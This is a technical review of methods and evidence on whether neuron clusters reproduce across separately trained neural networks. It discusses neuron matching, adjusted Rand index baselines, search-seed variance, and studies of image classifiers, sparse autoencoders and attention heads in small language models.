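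Ainsworth and colleagues wanted to merge networks, so they judged a matching by whether averaging the matched weights gave a network that still performed well. It did for wide networks trained on small images, but not for narrow ones. On the large ImageNet collection, matching removed 67% of the performance loss caused by averaging. Even if averaging caused no loss, some neurons could still be matched incorrectly, since a few wrong pairs may have little effect on the averaged network's performance.

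Matching three or more networks in pairs can give inconsistent results. Neuron a in the first network may match b in the second, and b may match c in the third, while a direct comparison of the first and third networks matches a with a different neuron. *Model Merging* (2026) therefore studies how to match several networks at once.

### Neurons without a counterpart

A one-to-one matching gives every neuron a partner, even when no good one exists. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, give the example of one network that represents faces with six neurons and another that uses five. Five of the six have good partners, and the matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. They trained four image classifiers from different random initial weights and found many neurons without a good partner. Between two of the networks, 17% of neurons in the first layer and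 92% in the fourth had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5.

Forced pairs can greatly reduce ARI. For example, suppose two networks each have 100 neurons in five clusters of 20. In every cluster, 12 neurons have true counterparts that are also clustered together in the other network, and the other eight have none. Pairing the leftover neurons at random gives an ARI of about 0.35, and dropping them raises it to 1. Both scores are correct, but they describe different sets of neurons, so a paper that drops unmatched neurons should report how many it dropped.

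In language models, most neurons may have no consistent counterpart in networks trained from other seeds. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activate on the same inputs across five training seeds. The share depends on the cut-off. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) also compared five seeds, and counted a neuron only if its best correlation with a neuron in another network exceeded its best correlation with random mixtures of that network's neurons by a fixed margin. At the last checkpoint studied, 11.3% of neurons qualified with a margin of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6.

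Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, instead keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's nearest neighbour by correlation, which leaves most neurons unmatched. The number of pairs grew roughly as the number of neurons to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. As networks grow from 40,000 neurons to two million, the share of neurons that are matched would therefore fall to between a third and a seventh of its original value. They compared models from different families, so the decline might differ for repeated training runs of one model.

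The matched neurons aren't a random sample either. Dravid and colleagues found that they respond to narrower sets of inputs than unmatched neurons do, and that this difference grows with model size. They attribute this to each network giving the most useful features their own neurons and mixing the others together in ways that vary between networks. An ARI calculated only on matched neurons may therefore be weak evidence of how the unmatched ones are organised.

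A neuron without a partner in the other network may still correspond to a combination of several neurons there. Li and colleagues predicted each neuron's activity from the other network's neurons, while penalising the use of many neurons. An average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second were enough for fairly good predictions. In the next three layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty.

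Soft matching allows this kind of splitting. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) gives each neuron in a network an equal share of a total weight and lets it divide that share among several partners. One can add up the shares that pass between each pair of clusters and calculate mutual information from the totals. But when the two networks have equally many neurons, as they do after ordinary retraining, the method reduces to one-to-one matching, and the sixth face neuron again gets an unrelated partner. *Convergent Learning* also describes semi-matching, which can match several neurons to the same partner. The sixth face neuron can then share a partner with another face neuron, but some neurons in the other network may have no partner.

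Another method, Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation that best maps one network's activity onto the other's. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) includes it alongside soft matching. Procrustes alignment is less useful for comparing clusters because each rotated neuron is a mixture of many original neurons, which may belong to different clusters.

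### When matching creates the agreement

If a researcher both matches and clusters neurons by activity, part of the agreement between two networks' clusters follows from the matching. Suppose a1 and a2 in network A correlate at 0.9, and each correlates at 0.9 with its partner in network B. Correlation is the cosine of the angle between two neurons' activity patterns, so each correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees. The two partners can therefore be at most 78 degrees apart, which means they correlate at 0.22 or more. If the parts of their activity not shared with a1 and a2 are unrelated, they correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. Even if a1 and a2 each correlated with their partners at only 0.5, the partners would typically correlate at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, well above the cut-off of 0.1 that *No Clustering, No Routing* uses for an edge.

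If an edge joins two neurons in one graph, an edge therefore probably joins their partners in the other, and almost certainly does when the matches are close. Close matches are interesting in themselves, but a paper shouldn't count them and the resulting cluster agreement as two independent pieces of evidence.

Chance can make the problem worse. With 4,000 candidate partners and 1,000 independent inputs, even a neuron with no counterpart would have a best correlation of about 0.11, or about 0.35 with only 100 inputs. If the researcher builds the graphs from the same inputs, the same sampling noise affects both the matches and the clusters. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses cross-validation, matching neurons on some of the data and scoring the match on the rest. Cross-validation would also work for clusters, but it would remove only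 the agreement due to chance.

A better safeguard is to match neurons using one kind of information and cluster them using another, such as matching by weights and clustering by activity, or the reverse. Using weights for both would bring back the same problem, because matched neurons with similar weights tend to have similar edges.

### Matching clusters by what they respond to

Another method matches whole clusters instead of individual neurons. Each cluster gets a profile, such as its average activity on each class of images or the drop in accuracy on each task when the cluster is switched off. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs clusters that have similar profiles across the two networks. Matched clusters can differ in size, with 30 neurons in one network and 40 in the other, for example.

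With only ten classes, very different clusters can have similar profiles. Averaging over many neurons also hides differences between them, so large clusters may all have profiles close to the layer's average. A fair test would compare the similarity of the matched clusters with that of random groups of the same sizes, paired in the same way. It should also check whether clusters with similar profiles respond to the same individual images, not just the same classes.

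Li and colleagues instead clustered the neurons of two networks together. They built one graph of the neurons in both networks, with edges for correlations within and between the networks. They then divided the graph with spectral clustering, which groups nodes using the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. One cluster contained four neurons from one network and three from the other, all of which responded to green objects.

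Clustering both networks' neurons together finds groups that one-to-one matching would miss, but it doesn't test whether two separate clusterings agree, because each network's neurons influence how the other's are grouped. The number of clusters with neurons from only one network is still informative, and in the third to fifth layers these seem to have made up roughly a quarter to a third of all clusters.

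### Comparing how networks group the same images

Separately trained networks have no neurons in common, but they can process the same images. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained image classifiers on broad categories, recorded a layer's response to each test image, and clustered the images within each category by the similarity of these responses. Because they clustered the same images for every network, they could calculate ARI between training runs without matching neurons. The runs recovered the true subcategories about equally well, but in most layers they grouped the images differently.

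Nguyen and Kornblith used Ward's method, which always gives the same result for the same data, so search seeds can't explain the disagreement. Its step-by-step merging may still amplify small differences between networks. One could check this by adding a little noise to one network's responses and clustering the images again.

Two networks could cluster images in the same way but organise their neurons differently, so agreement on images can't establish that neuron modules reappeared. For example, a rotation could mix all the neurons of a layer and still leave the distances between images unchanged.

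Whether two models count as similar can also depend on which relation between images one compares. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can pass one test of similarity and fail another. For example, if one model stretches large distances more than small ones, every image keeps the same nearest neighbours, but a similarity measure that uses the distances themselves may fall.

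### Several searches on each of several networks

Whichever method one uses, if the search is random, a low ARI between two trained networks may reflect differences between the networks or just between runs of the search. One can distinguish these by training several networks and searching each network's graph several times. Three networks with ten search seeds each give 30 partitions, which form 135 pairs from the same network and 300 from different networks.

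Suppose the three networks have exactly the same graph once their neurons are correctly matched. The graph has four near-optimal partitions, any two of which have an ARI of 0.2, and the search finds each equally often. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the table below.) Two searches return the same partition a quarter of the time, so the average ARI is

¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.2 = 0.40

whether the searches are on the same network or on different ones. A researcher who searched each network once would see an ARI of 0.2 between two networks in three cases out of four, and might conclude that retraining had produced different modules. But retraining changed nothing, and all the disagreement came from the search.

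Agreement between searches of the same network is thus an upper reference point, since it estimates the ARI one would expect if the networks were identical. A lower one comes from applying the whole procedure, including the matching, to networks that have learned nothing. The same ARI of 0.42 between trained networks can then mean three different things:

| Same network, different search seeds | Different trained networks | Different untrained networks | Likely explanation |
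|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.05 | The search causes nearly all the disagreement |
| 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.05 | Retraining, or errors in the matching, changed many of the clusters |
| 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.40 | Most of the agreement doesn't depend on learning |

The upper reference isn't a strict limit. Consensus partitions may agree better than single runs, so it would also be useful to compare the two networks' consensus partitions. One can also compare each partition with its closest match among the other network's runs. In the example with four partitions, ten runs on the second network would include an exact match about 94% of the time. The closest of several runs will always look better than a typical one, so the same calculation is needed within each network for comparison.

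If the clustering algorithm is deterministic, repeated searches on the same graph agree perfectly, so the upper reference is uninformative. For a correlation graph, rebuilding the graph from different data before each search gives a better reference.

Researchers have used several baselines for these comparisons. Dravid and colleagues applied their matching to untrained networks and found very few pairs. They also shuffled the inputs of one trained network, so that they compared its response to one piece of text with another trained network's response to a different piece, and found about 20 to 100 pairs. Shuffling tests what the matching finds when the networks' responses are unrelated. Untrained networks still have the same architecture and receive the same inputs, so they are the better test of whether learning matters. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) found some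 similarity between two untrained networks and attributes it to their initial weights coming from the same distribution.

The lower reference also has to repeat any selection the researcher made. If a paper reports the highest ARI across layers or resolution parameters, it should use the highest ARI across the same options for the untrained networks. This correction needs care when comparing models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues found that in one family of language models, correcting the best score over all layers for chance changed the trend with model size from positive (0.68) to negative (−0.85), because the chance level of the best score can vary between models.

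Most of the effort should go into training more networks. The 300 comparisons above come from only three networks, and we couldn't tell from a hundred more search seeds whether one of those networks was unusual. Five networks with five searches each give ten pairs of networks to compare, while two networks with 50 searches each give only one.

### What retraining changes

Papers use "a different seed" for changes that differ greatly in how much of the original network they preserve.

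When two networks start from different initial weights, neuron 17 in one doesn't correspond to neuron 17 in the other, so comparing their clusters requires one of the methods above. Comparing such networks is the strongest test of whether training tends to produce the same modules. Ainsworth and colleagues change the initial weights and the data order at the same time, which is reasonable for their purpose but can't show which change caused a difference.

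If two networks start from the same initial weights but train on data in a different order, neuron 17 is identical in both at first and may diverge during training. One can test how far the neurons have diverged by matching them between the networks without using their numbers. Comparing clusters by neuron number is reasonable if most neurons match the neuron with the same number in the other network. If few do, the networks need to be compared in the same way as networks with different initial weights.

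The most direct way to keep neuron identity is to train two copies of a shared checkpoint (a saved, partly trained network) on differently ordered data. One can then calculate ARI by neuron number, with no matching errors or unmatched neurons. However, both copies inherit any clusters the checkpoint already had. High agreement would show that those clusters survive more training, but not that they would form again from scratch. Using a checkpoint from early in training, before the clusters appear, would make the test more demanding.

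Nandan and colleagues tracked each neuron by its index within a training run. Over 80% of the neurons that had a close counterpart in another network at one checkpoint also had one at a later checkpoint, and in the last two layers the figure was usually above 90%. Only about 5% of all neurons had a counterpart at any given checkpoint, so the overlap is far greater than chance would produce. But the counterpart could be a different neuron each time, so a neuron could count as persistent even if its function had changed. Correlating each neuron's activity at one checkpoint with its own activity at the next would test this directly, and clustering the network at both checkpoints would show whether its groups had stayed together.

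## What retraining experiments have found

Most retraining experiments compare only the networks' modularity scores, which doesn't require matching neurons between runs. A few compare clusters, but usually clusters of things that are the same in every run, such as test images.

### Scores

The most thorough comparison of scores is in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which Filan and colleagues later replaced with the study of clusterability described earlier. They trained ten networks on each of three small-image datasets, and another ten on each with dropout. They deleted 90% of each network's weights during further training, divided its weight graph into four clusters, and calculated the normalised cut rather than Q. They did the same for 320 copies of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer.

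Dividing the normalised cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster:

| Images | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Edge weight leaving a cluster, trained | Edge weight leaving a cluster, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | No | 7 of 10 | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| MNIST (digits) | Yes | 10 of 10 | 46.0% | 51.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | No | 10 of 10 | 47.0% | 49.8% |
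| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Yes | 10 of 10 | 43.2% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | No | 1 of 10 | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | Yes | 9 of 10 | 46.0% | 49.9% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the result held in every network, but the effect was small. Without dropout, training reduced the weight leaving a cluster by three percentage points, and the paper calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

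On CIFAR-10 without dropout, even the score didn't reproduce. One network was more modular than all its shuffled copies, while five were less modular than all of theirs. The normalised cut also varied about eight times as much between trained networks as between shuffled copies. A researcher who trained only one network could have concluded that training makes networks more modular, or less modular. These networks classified only about 42% of new images correctly, so they may not be typical of networks that have learned their task well.

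The number of clusters matters too. With seven clusters instead of four, all ten MNIST networks beat every shuffle.

Networks can also produce a reproducible score without learning anything meaningful. The researchers trained ten networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. All ten beat every shuffle, and their average normalised cut was the same as that of the Fashion-MNIST networks. With 60,000 random images, too many to memorise, none of 20 networks beat every shuffle after ordinary training. Four of 20 did after training 50 times as long, though they still hadn't learned the labels. The researchers call that result somewhat ambiguous.

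The later study used fewer networks, 50 shuffles and 12 clusters. Some networks trained with a penalty on large weights had a normalised cut close to zero because small groups of neurons had almost separated from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained until this no longer happened. This is reasonable for describing the bulk of the network, but removing the runs that differed most from the others makes the scores look more reproducible than they were. The researchers also found clustering less stable on large ImageNet classifiers, and raised the number of random starts from 10 to 100. The search for clusters therefore added variation even without retraining.

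In their main experiments, both papers compare scores between networks but not which neurons are clustered together. They could have compared some cluster memberships without matching neurons, because the graphs of their fully connected networks include the input pixels and output classes as nodes. These make up 794 of the 1,818 nodes before pruning, and each represents the same pixel or class in every network. Ten networks would give 45 pairs for calculating the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the pixels' clusters, and the shuffled copies would provide a lower baseline.

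Such a comparison could also test an explanation in the later paper. Filan and colleagues trained some networks to add two digits shown side by side and give the last digit of the sum. Relative to their shuffled copies, these networks were more modular than networks shown two examples of the same digit. The researchers had expected this because separate groups of neurons could process the two halves of the image. If they do, the pixel clusters should divide down the middle of the image in every run, but the normalised cut doesn't measure where the clusters divide.

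### The same images in different clusters

Nguyen and Kornblith compared cluster membership between networks, but for clusters of images rather than neurons, and found the disagreement described earlier. In three copies of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the clusters' agreement with the true subcategories, measured by AMI, rose and fell across the layers in almost the same way. But the networks' clusters agreed little with each other in most layers, as measured by ARI.

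Some of this follows from how well the clusters matched the subcategories. Suppose that each run recovers equally large true groups, except for some images that it assigns to random clusters, and that the runs' errors are independent. The ARI between two runs is then about the square of each run's ARI with the true groups. If each run scores 0.9 against the true groups, the two runs score about 0.81 against each other, but if each scores 0.3, they score only about 0.09. Two runs with the same mediocre accuracy can therefore have very different clusters.

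This also fits an exception in the results. Nguyen and Kornblith made a second version of the data by assigning subcategories to broad categories at random, so that the images within a category had little in common. Networks trained on this version separated the subcategories much better, and clusters from different networks also matched much more closely in the last few layers.

In the other layers, ARI between networks was also low, so the networks evidently didn't share a strong grouping unrelated to the subcategories either. If every network had grouped the images by background colour, for example, AMI with the subcategories would have been low but ARI between networks would have been high.

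For VGG-16 on the original data, agreement was highest in the first convolutional layer. This agreement could reflect simple properties of the images that any network would preserve. Comparing untrained networks would have shown how much of the agreement comes from those properties, but the main comparison includes neither untrained networks nor the noise test suggested earlier.

Shi and colleagues describe one way in which networks that perform equally well could group images differently. A linear autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. Stretching the compressed data tenfold in one direction doesn't change the output if the reconstruction step reverses the stretch. But it does change the distances between compressed images, so a clustering program may group them differently. They prove that, in this model, the training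 procedure determines whether distances agree across runs. However, several of their predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions, so this explanation may not apply to the image classifiers.

### Clusters of recorded neurons

Clustering biological neurons also avoids the matching problem. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) trained artificial networks to predict how recorded neurons in animals respond to images and films. One part of each network turns the image into features, and each recorded neuron has its own list of weights for combining them. The researchers clustered the neurons by these lists. Each recorded neuron is the same cell in every training run, so they could calculate ARI directly.

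The usual method trains the network and then clusters the weights. Nellen and colleagues instead made clustering part of training:

1. Train the network to predict responses for a while, then use K-means to choose the initial cluster centres.
2. Calculate each neuron's probability of belonging to each cluster.
3. Update the centres and spreads of the clusters.
4. Adjust the network to predict responses better and, at the same time, to make its confident cluster assignments more confident.
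5. Repeat the last three steps for each batch of data.

One study used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which equals 1 when two clusterings are identical, to compare clusters across three training seeds. In the marmoset retina, where biologists recognise distinct cell types, the new method reached an ARI of 0.96, higher than clustering after training. Its clusters also matched the known cell types almost perfectly, including a type with only five cells.

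The number of cell types in the mouse visual cortex is unknown, so Nellen and colleagues tried every multiple of five clusters from 5 to 60. The new method roughly doubled ARI compared with clustering after training, though a doubled ARI can still be low. Every version of the method did better than clustering after training once there were at least 15 clusters. No number of clusters stood out, whereas they would have expected a clear peak at the true number if the neurons had belonged to distinct types. They conclude that these neurons probably form a continuum. ARI also doubled for 1,000 cells in area V4 of the macaque's visual cortex.

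Giving the clustering objective more weight made the clusters look better separated in plots, but past a certain weight, predictions got worse and ARI stopped rising. This is a reason not to judge neuron clusters by how distinct they look.

The study did not include a test on simulated neurons that vary continuously, which would have shown how much agreement the clustering objective produces when there are no types to find. For the standard method, the researchers kept the search seed fixed across the three networks. Varying it within each network would have shown how much of the low ARI came from the search.

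All the runs modelled the same recorded cells, whose responses were already fixed. Retraining the model is therefore more like re-clustering one trained network with a new estimate of its edges than like training a second network, so even the 0.96 doesn't show that modules reappear when a network forms again.

### Single neurons and learned features

The results of Li et al. and Gurnee et al. suggest that most neurons have no close counterpart in a retrained network, at least in language models and the deeper layers of image classifiers. Longer training seems unlikely to change this. At Nandan et al.'s main threshold, the share of neurons counted as universal rose only from 4.7% to 5.7% between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through training.

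Nandan and colleagues got the 5.7% by comparing one reference network with each of four others and averaging the results, so it isn't the share of neurons found in all five networks. That share could be close to 5.7% if the same neurons matched every time, or close to zero if different neurons matched in each comparison.

These figures are weak evidence about clusters. If universal neurons were spread evenly, a cluster of 30 would contain about two of them, too few to tell whether the cluster had reappeared. Nandan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied individual neurons, not families of them.

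Nandan and colleagues report that switching off the shared, or "universal", neurons changed the model's output substantially, while switching off all the others changed it very little. This would suggest that the shared neurons matter most, but it is hard to believe that removing about 94% of the neurons did less damage than removing about 6%. They describe the other neurons as a control group, so they may have switched off only a sample of them. The result needs a clearer description before it can support the idea of a shared core.

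Other researchers have replaced neurons with features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to describe a model's activity using a few items from a long list. They can retrain the autoencoder while leaving the model alone, which tests whether the description reproduces. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) did this for lists of three lengths:

| Features in the list | Matched with the other seed | With a match in every longer list, original seed | With a match in every longer list, other seed |
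|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 48.8% |

In the last row, the share of features that persist in longer lists differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the two seeds, even though nearly half of the features had no match. Modularity scores can likewise be similar across seeds even when the clusters differ.

Smaller sets of autoencoder features reproduce better across training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that when an autoencoder with only 15 features was trained five times, 93.3% of the features matched across runs on average, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.7. The paper contrasts this with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions almost never have a similarity of 0.7, so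 chance can't explain these matches. But every run used the same language model and the same activations, so the result doesn't show that a retrained language model would have the same features.

### Attention heads in four networks

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained four copies of a small language model with different initial weights and data orders, then compared them. Each copy has two layers of eight attention heads and about three million parameters.

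For each token (a word or piece of a word) and each head, they estimated whether the head helps or hinders the prediction of that token. Each token in its context then has a list of 16 numbers, one for each head. They mapped 260,000 examples with UMAP, which places tokens with similar lists close together.

Word endings, numbers and repeated sequences appeared in roughly the same regions of all four maps, and Wang and colleagues describe "an astonishing degree of universality". The clearest difference was that a group of spaces and line breaks split off from the main body of the map during training in only two of the four networks.

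They judged this similarity by eye and give no agreement score. The overall shape is weak evidence, because a single direction accounts for 95% of the variation in the network they studied most closely, and that alone would make a map long and thin. The figure was 99% early in training, when the map hardly separated the types of token. The positions of the token types within the map are better evidence. The average results for each type also followed similar curves during training, and these curves don't depend on how UMAP draws the map.

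One could measure the agreement by giving all four networks the same tokens, calculating the distances between the tokens' lists in each network, and correlating these distances between networks. Repeating this early in training would provide a lower reference point.

The maps show groups of tokens rather than groups of heads. However, the paper also lists the heads that earlier work on the same models had identified as having particular roles:

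| Network | Attend to the previous token | Attend to the current token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The number before the colon is the layer, and the number after it is the head's position in that layer. All three roles appear in every network, always in the same layer, but the heads that perform them vary. Two of the roles have one head in some networks and two in others.

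This makes it possible to calculate how much ARI could miss. If each role is a cluster and the remaining heads form a fourth, comparing networks 1 and 2 by head number gives an ARI of 0.00. Matching heads with the same role wherever possible raises it to 0.59. It can't reach 1 because network 1 has two more heads with known roles than network 2, and these have to be matched with heads that have no known role. Networks 1 and 4 would score 1 under this matching, but only because it uses the roles that define the clusters. A moderate ARI between two networks can therefore mean that the same roles reappeared but the networks used different numbers of heads for them.

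### The missing comparison

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that reports ARI or AMI between clusters of neurons in separately trained artificial networks. The searches covered only the first ten results each, so such a study may exist. The closest result for artificial neurons is still the joint clustering by Li and colleagues, which doesn't test whether separate clusterings agree.

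In 2019, Yang and colleagues described functional clusters in recurrent networks trained on 20 tasks. Such networks would suit a comparison across seeds based on what each cluster responds to, because every training run uses the same tasks, and 20 tasks give a more detailed profile than the ten classes of a typical image dataset.

For language models, much of the material is already available. The five GPT-2 models that Nandan and colleagues compared are public, and the method in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* could quickly build a graph of each model's attention heads. A researcher could match heads across models by what they attend to on the same text, cluster them by their weights, and search each graph several times to measure how well the clusters agree within and between networks.
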